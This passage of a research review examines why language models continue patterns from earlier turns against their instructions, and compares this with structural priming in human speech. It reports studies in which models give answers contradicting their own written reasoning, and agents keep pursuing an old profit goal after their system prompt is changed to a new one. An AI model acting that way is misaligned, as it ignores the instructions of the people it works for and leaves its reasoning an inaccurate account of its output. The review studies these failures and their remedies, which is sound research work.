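All three explanations of the failure can account for the improvement. If the instruction has too little weight, restating it just before the answer should help. If the model infers what the user wants, reasoning lets it consider other explanations for the contrary replies. If copying heads cause the failure, a reasoning trace that mentions "USA" several times could lead them to copy "USA" instead. The reasoning also separates the answer from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which could weaken an induction head's match with the earlier replies.

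Reasoning protects some kinds of answers more than others. When Tulu 3 8B reasoned before answering in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which cues changed correct answers fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Reasoning lets a model recompute a sum, but not derive a fact it can't reliably recall. When an instruction conflicts with a pattern, the model can reread the instruction, but that may not settle whether the user meant it.

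### What the reasoning traces show

Camassa and Shiller published three traces from Hermes-4 70B. In the Russian and French trace, the model decided that the user had probably meant French, which is the kind of reasoning the inference account predicts. However, the model had already written the French translation in the trace before it first mentioned that the instruction asked for Russian. Copying or a function vector for French may therefore have led to the answer, and the model may have come up with the explanation about the user afterwards.

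In the "USA" and "EU" trace, after eight replies that went against the instruction, the model identified "EU" as a mistake and wrote "So the response should be 'USA'." It then output "EU". The model's inferences about what the user wanted can't easily explain this, because it had concluded in writing that it should follow the instruction. Copying fits better, but a mechanism that simply promoted recent words should have produced "USA", which the model had just repeated. An induction head that matched the start of the earlier replies could still have promoted "EU".

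The model reasoned differently in the remaining trace, where the instruction was to say "I hate being helpful" but eight earlier replies had said "I love being helpful". It took those replies as evidence of what the assistant could do, rather than what the user wanted. It concluded that the assistant "is programmed to respond positively" and continued the pattern.

Three selected traces can't show how common any of these failures is, but mismatches between reasoning and answers also occur elsewhere. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), users challenged correct answers for eight rounds. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed to a wrong answer on 12% of questions with reasoning on and 30% with it off. In about half the cases where it first gave a wrong answer with reasoning on, its reasoning had still reached the correct one. In 84% of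 these mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most probable answer right after the reasoning, so the error probably arose while the model was writing its final reply.

A model's written reasoning and final answer can also disagree without a misleading pattern. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 chains of seven logical operations. In all 31 of its errors, every written step was correct but the declared answer was wrong. When the researchers showed the model each chain in a new conversation, it identified the right result every time. On its own, the "EU" trace is therefore weak evidence for copying. A better test would collect many such traces and ablate the copying heads only while the model writes its final reply. If copying caused the mismatch, the model should then output "USA" more often given the same reasoning.

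### Is following the pattern always an error?

Camassa and Shiller count every continuation of the pattern as a failure to follow the instruction, but examples sometimes show what a user wants better than the instruction does. If a developer writes "Keep answers short" and then supplies ten careful examples of three paragraphs each, the developer would probably prefer another three-paragraph answer to a single sentence. Examples can also change what an instruction appears to mean, which is how *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* frames its results.

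The case for calling "EU" an error is stronger, because the instruction is precise and covers every question in the conversation. The user's failure to object is only weak evidence of a change of mind, since a user testing the model would also carry on. But after 50 replies without a complaint, some people might doubt the instruction too. Camassa and Shiller didn't ask any people to continue the conversations, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'. Their exact-match scoring for fixed phrases also gives no credit to a model that points out the conflict and asks which answer the user wants.

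In the trace that concludes "USA", the answer "EU" is an error whatever the user wanted, because it contradicts the model's own conclusion. The French trace is harder to judge because its answer follows from its conclusion, but the conclusion is questionable.

The mechanisms that spread misleading information also spread useful information, so a fix that weakens them can suppress both. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggested answer to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. Weakening copying heads in a chat could similarly make a model worse at learning from good examples.

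### Training models to ignore misleading context

Consistency training is meant to be more selective. The model first answers a clean prompt, and developers then train it to behave the same way when the prompt also contains something irrelevant. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried matching either the model's replies or its internal activations. Both methods worked about equally well at making Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's beliefs.

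*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a problem closer to pattern-following. After reading biographical facts about a person, a model may start answering as that person. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, with the model's own normal answers as targets. Training on these answers stopped the model from adopting any of 44 identities, 43 of which were not in the training data. Training it to keep the same attention patterns gave only partial protection, so changing where heads attend may not be enough.

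The same method could use conversations with and without contrary replies, with the instructed answer as the target in both, but neither study tried this. Developers would have to decide in advance which earlier replies the model should ignore. If they trained only on conversations where the instruction was right, the model might learn to ignore examples that a user wanted it to follow.

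## When the pattern is the model's own earlier output

In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the experimenters wrote the replies that broke the instruction. In ordinary use the model writes its own replies, so a run of them can contradict the instruction only if the model breaks it unprompted or the instruction changes partway through. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using models that manage a simulated stock portfolio.

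### Changing the instruction partway through

The model first ran for 15 steps with a system prompt to maximise profit. The experimenters then edited the prompt to make low emissions the goal instead, and the same model continued for ten more steps. The text now had the same layout as Camassa and Shiller's transcripts, except that the model itself had chosen the actions that conflicted with the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched reliably.

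The failure therefore also occurs with a model's own output, but not always in the same models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the weakest models against inserted replies. But the tasks differ greatly, because a trading agent receives new market data at every step.

The simulated messages to the agent always argued against its current goal, so after the switch they argued for profit. These messages may have contributed to the failures, but both models that failed had resisted this kind of pressure for 30 steps when their own history agreed with the system prompt. The idea that the models gave the system prompt too little weight doesn't explain the results well either. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, while the Gemini models usually obeyed the user.

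In an earlier study using the same trading simulation, Arike and colleagues (*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025) filled the agent's history with meaningless replies. The more replies they added, the further agents strayed from their goal. They attribute this to pattern-matching rather than to the instruction being further back in the context.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

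Another way to test the influence of a model's own replies is to remove them from a finished conversation and have the model answer again. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five models and six kinds of task, using conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. They kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

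The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but this small change combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming, where earlier drafts are often useful. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement corrected 51% of failures and spoiled 15% of successes. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues found that the edited history scored 0.36 higher than a second attempt on the unedited one. Most of these conversations had originally gone badly, so the gain would probably be smaller in a typical sample.

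The improvement came more from removing the content of the earlier replies than from shortening the history. In a set of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised it by 0.068. But the earlier replies in these conversations were often premature answers to incomplete questions, so the experiment measures how strongly models stick to old answers, not how often they break explicit instructions.

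In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real chats. A second model judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from earlier replies. The most common type was "intent override", in which the model continued with its earlier content or approach even though the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asked a smaller model for reflections on some code and got another version of the code.

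When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found a problem in any of the 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply can't carry over an error that is no longer in the conversation, and they didn't rerun the cases with the original history for comparison. The earlier replies also came from logged ChatGPT conversations, so GPT-5.2 was continuing another model's text.

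### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model can also continue a pattern of making mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

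To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues wrote histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Even after a history with no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

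Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as errors were added to the history. Sinha and colleagues say in one place that size doesn't reduce self-conditioning and in another that it increases it. Larger models start from a higher accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further, which may account for some of the apparent increase.

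Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were. Asking other models to work step by step did not protect them from earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written steps from earlier turns, these models stopped writing steps, following the pattern of their earlier replies.

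Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models reason about each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the text. They add that the models don't refer back to earlier totals in their reasoning. That claim is hard to reconcile with their definition of accuracy, since a model that recalculated the total from the beginning would get a different number from one that added correctly to a wrong total.

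Copying exact tokens is a poor explanation for self-conditioning, because each new total is usually a number that hasn't appeared before. The model may instead infer from the history that the text it is continuing was written by someone who is bad at addition. Sinha and colleagues didn't examine activations, so this remains a guess.

Their histories were also artificial. For evidence from real runs, they read annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent that kept rewording the same unsuccessful search. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

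### Conversational inertia

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, connect this kind of repetition to attention. They found that a model writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, attends disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. On a plot of attention between two replies, this pattern appears as a diagonal line. They call the tendency to imitate earlier replies conversational inertia, and use this diagonal attention to measure it.

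Diagonal attention is the attention from each token of a new reply to tokens within five places of the same position in earlier replies. Averaged over all heads in the final layer, it made up about 2% of total attention in Qwen3-8B and 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also repeated its previous action more often in a crafting game, in 28% of steps compared with 6% for Llama. As conversations grew longer, attention to earlier replies rose while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

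Induction heads could produce such a diagonal. If every reply uses the same template, the token that followed an earlier match is at roughly the same position in its reply as the token the model is about to write. But heads that track position or format would also produce a diagonal, and averaging over all heads makes it impossible to tell which kind is responsible.

The agents worked in eight text environments:

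- a simulated online shop (WebShop)
- household chores (ALFWorld)
- crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft)
- a maze
- a grid with holes to avoid (FrozenLake)
- the number puzzle 2048
- Hangman
- the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour

In the maze, Wan and colleagues started agents from the same position with one of two four-move histories. One led directly to the position, and the other went right, left, right, left. In episodes of up to 60 steps, agents that could see only their last six rounds scored just 3.1 after the looping history. The inserted moves left their view after a few steps, so any later effect must have come through the agents' own moves, which can continue the inserted pattern, or through the places those moves took them.

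### Training on short and long histories

To reduce inertia, Wan and colleagues developed Context Preference Learning, which trains a model to prefer the actions it chooses with a short history. It works in four steps:

1. At each step of a task, the model chooses one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the last few rounds.
2. The environment carries out the action based on the full history. Both histories therefore follow the worse path, which gives the model practice at escaping from it.
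3. After at least 20 steps, the researchers save the two actions as a preference pair if they differ. The short-history action is the preferred one, and no score from the environment is needed.
4. They train the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, always showing it the short history.

The training loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log (π(a_short | C) / π_ref(a_short | C)) − β log (π(a_long | C) / π_ref(a_long | C)) ) ]

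where C is the short history, π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the short-history action more probable relative to the long-history one than the original model did.

The researchers collected 1,000 pairs from each environment and trained 0.4% of the model's parameters. The table shows average scores out of 100 across the eight environments, before and after this training. GPT-4o-mini was tested only without the training.

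| History the agent sees | Qwen3-8B | After training | Llama-3.1-8B | After training | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Cut to one round whenever it reaches 12 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 71.1 |
| The same cut, plus summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 67.5 |

Qwen improved by 2 to 5 points, but Llama hardly changed. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama gained less because it had less inertia to begin with. The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

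Training also lowered Qwen's diagonal attention by about 11%, a larger drop than in its overall attention to earlier replies. Wan and colleagues present this as evidence that imitation harms performance, but say they haven't shown that diagonal attention is the cause. Training could have improved the agent's choices in some other way and changed its attention as a side effect. To test whether diagonal attention is the cause, they would have to block it in an otherwise unchanged model.

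Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. In Qwen3-14B, how much the model attended to an earlier reply did not predict whether removing that reply helped or made no difference. Blocking attention to the reply had a clear effect in only one of the three kinds of task in their main analysis.

### Robots that continue the old task

A system can continue an earlier pattern even with no earlier text to copy. *DERAIL* (2026) studies robot policies, models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers changed the instruction while the robot was moving, for example from picking up a red block to picking up a blue one. They also discarded all planned movements and stored context, so the policy had only the new instruction and its current observations.

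The robots completed the new task less often when the switch came later. In one simulated benchmark, the best of five policies succeeded 94% of the time when the switch came at step 10 and 59% when it came at step 25. The worst policy's success rate fell from 41% to 12%. In a second benchmark, the policy started with the arm partway through another task but never received the instruction for that task, and it usually failed.

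Many of these failures may simply be due to an awkward starting position. Three of the policies completed a wrong task in 15% to 18% of their failures, and the other two did so in 3% or less. In some of the remaining failures, the policy may have drifted towards the old target without reaching it.

The researchers also measured how much a new instruction shifted the attention of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, across the image. They calculated this shift as ½ Σ |p_j − q_j|, where p_j and q_j are the shares of attention on image patch j under the two instructions. After 24 steps of a task, the shift was 46.1% smaller than at the start in the main camera's view and 54.6% smaller in the wrist camera's view. These figures come from four tasks with one run each, and don't show that attention caused the failures.

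Changing the camera images gave causal evidence that they drove the policy's behavior. When the researchers told the policy to "remain still" as its gripper approached a bowl, it lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It did so in 17 of 20 trials when they masked everything except the robot and the bowl, and in none when they froze both camera views at their initial images. The sight of a gripper near an object seems to trigger the rest of the grasp, probably because the training demonstrations almost always continue that way.

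The state of a long task may affect a language model working on it in a similar way. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, models took over a portfolio from a weaker model that had pursued the wrong goal. Most invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Copying earlier actions would have led them to buy more of the wrong stocks, so their failure to sell had more to do with what the portfolio already held.

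### Which remedies help

Trimming the history produced the largest gains for Wan and colleagues' agents. Cutting it to one round whenever it reached 12 raised Qwen3-8B's score by 14.5 points over the full history, about three times the gain from training alone. This worked better than always keeping six rounds, which gave a similar average length, perhaps because a single round can't contain a repeated pattern. In the maze, trimming raised the score after the looping history from 3.1 to 32.8. Sinha and colleagues also found that showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, in a task where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

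Trimming can also remove useful information. GPT-4o-mini did better on household chores with its full history (62.0) than with periodic trimming (54.5), probably because the agent has to remember where it has already looked. Trimming also can't show which mechanism caused a failure, because it removes both the words an attention head could copy and the evidence from which the model could infer a different task.

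Summarizing the history has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and a judge often preferred the resulting answers to those based on the full text. Wan and colleagues deleted rounds from their agents' history, and adding summaries of those rounds worked no better on average than deletion alone.

Clearer or repeated instructions helped less consistently. Menon and colleagues told models that the whole budget, including stocks they already held, had to serve the goal. This largely fixed GPT-5-mini's behaviour after it took over from a weaker model, but made little difference to most other models. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn. Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, then failed sooner because the checks filled the available context. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. A new instruction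 late in a conversation can still work well, as it did in Canaverde and colleagues' tests.

*DERAIL* left the robot's observations alone and corrected its movements instead. At each step, the researchers asked the policy what it would do under the new instruction and under the instructions for competing tasks, then pushed the movement away from the competing ones:

a = a_new + λ Σ_h (a_new − a_h) / d_h

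Here a_new is the movement under the new instruction, a_h is the movement for competing task h, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is strongest when the arm is close to its usual path for task h, because the distance d_h is small there. For a policy called π0.5, the correction raised success from 5.8% to 54.6% when the instruction changed midway through the old task.

The researchers then trained π0.5 on successful runs that used the correction. When the model was tested without the correction, its success rate after early switches rose from 23.3% to 57.1%. Training on the same number of ordinary successful runs gave 32.5%.

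## Structural priming in people, and when ease of production beats meaning

People also tend to repeat what they have recently said or heard. English speakers commonly describe a gift with either a double-object structure ("The man gave the boy the ball") or a prepositional structure ("The man gave the ball to the boy"). A speaker who has just heard or used one of these structures is more likely to use it in the next sentence, even to describe a different event in different words. Psychologists call this structural priming and the earlier sentence the prime.

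Both structures describe the same event, so a speaker who follows the prime still says what they mean. Fewer experiments test what people do when the easier wording is less accurate.

### Repeating a structure without its words

Pickering and Ferreira (2008) review the early research in *Structural Priming*. In a 1982 experiment, Dutch shopkeepers tended to answer "At five o'clock" when asked "At what time does your shop close?" and "Five o'clock" when asked "What time does your shop close?" But the shopkeepers may have been repeating a word, or fitting their answer to the question.

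Kathryn Bock's 1986 experiment, which became the standard design, removed the link between question and answer. Participants, who believed they were taking a memory test, repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture. After "The referee was punched by one of the fans", they were more likely to describe the picture with a passive, such as "The church is being struck by lightning". After "One of the fans punched the referee", they were more likely to say "Lightning is striking the church". The same effect appeared with the two sentence structures that can describe a gift or a sale.

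Bock and her colleagues also found evidence against two explanations that don't involve structure. One was that a passive, which mentions the person or thing affected first, drew attention to the church in the picture. Speakers should then also have said "The church is burning" more often, but they didn't. The other was that speakers were repeating the word "to". However, "The secretary was baking a cake for her boss" led to as many descriptions with "to" as "The secretary was taking a cake to her boss" did.

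Sentences about places had the same effect as sentences in which someone receives something, such as a boss who gets a cake, so speakers were probably not just repeating the order of the roles. Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, cite a finding that "The wealthy widow drove her Mercedes to the church" primed descriptions such as "The girl handed a paintbrush to the man", although the church doesn't receive anything. "Susan brought a book to study" did not prime them, although it has a similar rhythm and also contains "to".

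### How much a repeated verb adds

Pickering and Branigan tested whether priming is stronger when both sentences use the same verb. In their first experiment, 36 participants completed booklets of unfinished sentences. The prime "The racing driver showed the torn overall" encouraged them to finish with "to" and a person, while "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic" encouraged them to finish with a thing. The second fragment, "The patient showed", allowed either structure. In half of the trials, the prime used a different verb, such as "gave". The table shows how participants completed the second fragment.

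| Structure of the first sentence | Verb | Prepositional | Double-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | Same | 47% | 22% |
| Double-object | Same | 29% | 38% |
| Prepositional | Different | 40% | 25% |
| Double-object | Different | 35% | 29% |

About a third of the completions fit neither structure. When the verb was the same, participants repeated the earlier structure 17.2 percentage points more often than they switched to the other one. When the verb was different, the gap was 4.4 points and not statistically reliable across participants.

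Pickering and Branigan therefore ran a second experiment with 64 participants, with two primes before each target and a different verb in all three sentences. By the same measure, the gap was about 18 points. Two primes with different verbs had about as much effect as one prime with the same verb, although the two experiments used different participants and sentences. In three further experiments, priming was no weaker when the form of the verb changed, for example from "showed" to "shows" or "was showing". So the boost seems to depend on repeating the verb, but not its exact form.

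### The size of the effect

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, combined 343 experimental conditions from 69 papers. They measured priming with an odds ratio:

OR = [p_same / (1 − p_same)] / [p_other / (1 − p_other)]

Here p_same is how often speakers use a structure after a prime with that structure, and p_other is how often they use it otherwise. The average odds ratio was 1.67 when the prime and target shared no important words and 3.26 when they shared at least one. The shared word was usually a repeated verb, but related words and translations also counted.

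Mahowald and colleagues explain that a structure used 50% of the time without priming would rise to 63% in the first case (an odds ratio of 1.67) and 77% in the second (3.26). But their "unprimed" figure generally came from trials in which the prime had the opposite structure. If the two primes shift the odds equally in opposite directions from 50%, an odds ratio of 1.67 means the structure is used 56% of the time after one prime and 44% after the other. An odds ratio of 3.26 means 64% and 36%. A single prime therefore has a smaller effect than their example suggests.

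Structural priming is well established. Mahowald and colleagues found no evidence of major selective reporting among experiments that tested whether a structure shows priming at all, and they estimated that these experiments had an 82% chance of detecting a real effect. The estimate was only 53% for experiments on what strengthens or weakens priming, so a single result of that kind is less reliable. The boost from shared words is better supported, since its average is based on 123 conditions.

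### Leftover activation and learning

Pickering and Branigan attribute priming to activation that remains after a speaker finishes a sentence. In their model, every verb has a node in the speaker's mental dictionary, linked to nodes for the structures it can take. Verbs that allow the same structure share its node. Saying "gave the ball to the boy" activates the node for "give", the node for the prepositional structure and the link between them. The activation fades gradually.

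If the next sentence uses "send", only the leftover activation in the structure's node favours the prepositional form. If it uses "give" again, the link favours that form too. This explains why priming occurs between different verbs but is stronger when the verb is repeated.

The model explains less well how long priming lasts. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, found that it survived ten unrelated sentences between the prime and the picture. Bock, Dell and colleagues (2007) found that it also lasted this long when participants heard the primes without repeating them. Short-lived activation should have faded by then. Mahowald and colleagues found that the boost from shared words fades quickly but the rest of the effect fades slowly, so leftover activation may explain only the boost. Pickering and Ferreira note that people with amnesia also show structural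 priming, so the lasting part probably doesn't require a conscious memory of the prime.

In 2006, Chang, Dell and Bock proposed that the lasting part of structural priming is a form of learning. Their computer model, as described in *Unifying structural priming effects on syntactic choices and timing of sentence generation* (Segaert, Wheeldon and Hagoort, 2016), predicts the next word of a sentence, compares its prediction with the word that actually comes, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. The adjustments remain until later sentences change them. In people, this learning would be implicit, meaning it happens without any intention to learn.

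A simplified version of the rule is

Δw = η (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the listener gave the structure in advance, η is a learning rate and Δw is the change in how strongly the listener favours that structure. Suppose a listener expects an active sentence 90% of the time and a passive 10% of the time. A passive then produces a change of 0.9η, and an active only 0.1η.

The rule predicts that rarer structures will prime more strongly, and experiments have found this inverse frequency effect many times. Passives prime more strongly than actives. The rarer way to describe giving also primes more strongly in both Dutch, where it is the double-object structure, and German, where it is the prepositional one. The effect also varies from verb to verb. Dutch speakers use the double-object structure less with "doorgeven" (to pass) than with "geven" (to give), and a double-object prime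 has a larger effect when it contains "doorgeven".

Part of the difference between actives and passives could be an artefact of measuring in percentages. Multiplying the odds by 1.67 raises a structure from 10% to 16%, but raises one that starts at 90% only to 94%. This can't explain the difference between the Dutch verbs, because among structures that speakers use less than half the time, the same multiplication raises the rarer one by fewer percentage points.

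Learning also explains why the effects of several primes add up. Segaert and colleagues cite an experiment in which speakers' choices depended on how often each structure had appeared earlier in the session, and another in which the effect of such exposure lasted a week.

Priming may be stronger in children than in adults. *A meta analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children* combined 37 studies and found an average effect that would raise the use of a structure from 50% to 81%. The equivalent figure across all of Mahowald and colleagues' adult conditions is about 70%. Children have less experience of language, so each sentence might change their expectations more, but the studies of children and adults also used different tasks. *Structural Priming in Sentence Production* (Bencini, 2025) describes how the learning account has encouraged research on whether people keep learning language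 this way throughout life.

### Choosing a structure and starting to speak

Neither account was designed to predict how quickly people begin a sentence. Segaert and colleagues' two-stage competition model divides this time into two parts:

T = T_selection + T_planning

In the selection stage, the possible structures compete, and each inhibits the others in proportion to its own activation. Selection takes longer when their activations are closer. In the planning stage, the speaker prepares the chosen structure.

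A prime always shortens planning, but its effect on selection depends on which structure it favours. Priming the more common structure increases its lead over the alternative, which speeds up selection unless the lead was already too large for the increase to matter. Priming the rarer structure narrows the gap, so speakers choose that structure more often but take longer to decide. If a passive prime shortened planning by 20 milliseconds and lengthened selection by the same amount, speakers would use more passives without starting them any sooner.

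In two experiments, Segaert and colleagues found that primes increased the use of passives but not actives, while the effect on starting times was stronger for actives. In the second experiment, repeating the verb increased the use of passives further. Speakers also began passives faster after a prime, but only when the verb was repeated and they had already encountered many passives. The inverse frequency effect therefore applies to which structure people choose, but can be reversed in how quickly they start speaking.

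### A choice that meaning leaves open

Almost all of this research uses alternatives that mean nearly the same thing. Mahowald and colleagues included only pairs of structures with "close to the same meaning". They also left out 43 of 386 conditions because speakers almost always or almost never used one of the structures. Pickering and Branigan counted a completion only if the writer could have expressed it grammatically in the other structure.

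Standard priming experiments therefore show that repetition can decide between sentence structures that express the same meaning, but not that it can override what the speaker means. A speaker who has just repeated a sentence about a rock climber selling cocaine may reuse its structure to describe a picture of a man reading to a boy, but still describes the man and the boy.

A bias of this size would do little against a strong preference based on meaning. Suppose one description fits a picture so much better that speakers choose it 99% of the time. If priming multiplied the odds of the other description by 1.67, its share would rise from 1% to 1.7%. The larger ratio of 3.26 would raise it to 3.2%. This calculation assumes that priming changes the odds by the same factor when the alternatives differ in meaning, which the standard experiments don't test.

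Some kinds of priming may depend on similar meaning. Mahowald and colleagues' sample includes research by Bunger and colleagues on how people describe motion. "The woman entered a cave" and "The woman drove into a cave" differ in structure, but only the second mentions that she drove. Bunger and colleagues found no priming of motion descriptions when the prime and the new event had no concepts in common. This is compatible with the results for passives and gifts, where unrelated sentences do prime each other. But when a structure also determines which parts of an event a speaker mentions, repeating the structure may not be enough to produce priming.

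### When the easier word fits less well

Experiments can test whether ease overrides meaning only if the alternatives differ in how well they express what the speaker means. Psychologists use "accessibility" to mean how easily a speaker can retrieve and produce a word or structure at a given moment. In good-enough production, a speaker uses an accessible word that is close enough to the intended meaning, such as saying "cat" instead of "kitten" because "cat" comes to mind more readily.

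Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022), in *Good-Enough Production*, take the term "good-enough production" from a 2003 picture-naming study by Ferreira and Griffin, in which speakers gave a picture the wrong name more often when the experimenters had primed the sound of that name. So a word's accessibility can contribute to outright errors. But naming errors don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an easier word, because researchers rarely know exactly what a speaker means. For example, a person who says "cat" instead of "kitten" may not care whether the animal is young.

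Koranda and colleagues solved this problem by inventing words with exact meanings. Across four experiments, 181 adults learned eight words, such as "pim" and "vorg", for eight compass directions spaced 45° apart. Four of the words came up four times as often as the others during training. Participants then played a game in which they typed one word to guide elves to buried treasure, whose direction was shown by an arrow. Many arrows pointed between the directions of a frequent word and a rare one, and were at least 2° closer to one of them.

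The game rewarded accuracy much more than speed. A word that matched the arrow exactly earned 45 points, and a word that was 45° off earned nothing. Answering 300 milliseconds faster changed the score by only about 4%. Participants knew the rare words well. With unlimited time after the game in the first experiment, they recalled 97.4% of both the practised and the rare words.

Even so, they often chose a practised word when a rare one was closer. In the table, the boundary shift is how much farther away a practised word could be and still be chosen as readily as a rare one. The next column shows how often people would choose the closer word if it was practised, at a distance where they would choose it half the time if it was rare. These percentages follow from the odds that Koranda and colleagues report. The last column repeats the calculation for participants who recalled every word at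 the end.

| Experiment | Participants | Boundary shift (95% interval) | Choice of practised word | With perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 3.1° (1.3° to 4.9°) | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 44 | 7.2° (4.0° to 10.5°) | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 55 | 6.0° (3.0° to 9.0°) | 76% | 73% |
| 4 | 43 | 3.8° (0.8° to 6.8°) | 68% | 60% |

Each degree was worth about one point before the adjustment for speed, so the advantage of practice was roughly three to seven points out of 45. People gave up a little accuracy to use an easier word. When the arrow pointed close to a rare word's direction, they usually used that word.

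The experiments also tested other explanations. Participants saw their score after every answer in the first two experiments but only after every eighth answer in the third, where the shift was still 6.0°. In all three, participants had also seen the directions of the practised words more often, so familiarity with those directions could have caused the preference. The fourth experiment equalised exposure by showing the other directions more often before any words were taught. The shift remained, but it was no longer statistically significant among the 33 participants with perfect recall.

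Ease of production may not be the whole explanation. When an arrow in the game was close to a learned direction, that direction belonged to a practised word four times as often as to a rare one. Participants could have learned that the treasure was usually in the practised words' directions. They might also have been less sure exactly which direction a rare word meant. The recall test showed that they could produce the right word for a learned direction, but not that they knew precisely how far an arrow was from it. An unsure participant might reasonably have preferred the word that had been right more often.

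### Frequency and recent repetition

The practised words in the compass experiments were more frequent overall, but participants had usually typed them more recently too. *Good-enough production with repetition* (Koranda and MacDonald, 2020) studied earlier repetition separately, using pictures with two common names, one more usual than the other. Some participants read the less usual name aloud early in the experiment and saw the picture at least 50 trials later. They were more likely to use that name than participants who had not read it.

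Those who still used the more usual name took longer to say it, which suggests that the two names were competing. A single word, like a sentence structure, can therefore remain more accessible over a long gap. But both names suited the picture, so meaning again did little to determine the choice.

In *Accessibility factors that lead to good-enough language production*, Lee, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2022) asked participants to type names for pictures of insects and musical instruments. To encourage precision, they paid ten cents for a correct specific name, such as "bee", five cents for "insect", and nothing for a wrong name. They analysed 40 participants in each of three experiments.

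People gave a picture's correct specific name more often when it was a common word, and this was the largest effect in the study. In the second experiment, participants first decided whether strings of letters were real words. They were more likely to use a picture's name later if it had been among the strings, especially if it was a rare word. In the third experiment, seeing the name of a similar-looking insect or instrument could make people less accurate. Seeing "bee" made them less likely to name a wasp correctly, but seeing "wasp" didn't have the same effect on naming a bee.

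The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Lee and colleagues limited some answers to three seconds, which reduced correct specific names in the second experiment but not in the first or third. When they combined all three experiments, the limit multiplied the odds of a correct specific name by 0.68, which would lower a rate of 55% to about 45%. The timed pictures always came after the untimed ones, so tiredness could have contributed.

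Participants may also have answered "insect" because they couldn't remember the specific name, rather than to save effort. Guessing a specific name earned a higher reward on average only if the guess was more than 50% likely to be right, so "insect" was often the better answer for someone who was unsure. In a final test, participants matched names to pictures almost perfectly, but they only had to choose between two pictures. Wrong specific names, such as "wasp" for a bee, were more common than general ones in all three experiments. Some of these may have been good-enough answers and others mistakes.

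The studies of structure, frequency and repetition differ both in what the experimenters changed and in whether the easier option was worse:

| Study | What made an option easier | Was the easier option less accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickering and Branigan | Using the same structure in the previous sentence | No |
| Koranda and MacDonald | Reading one name for a picture at least 50 trials earlier | Hardly, since both names were common |
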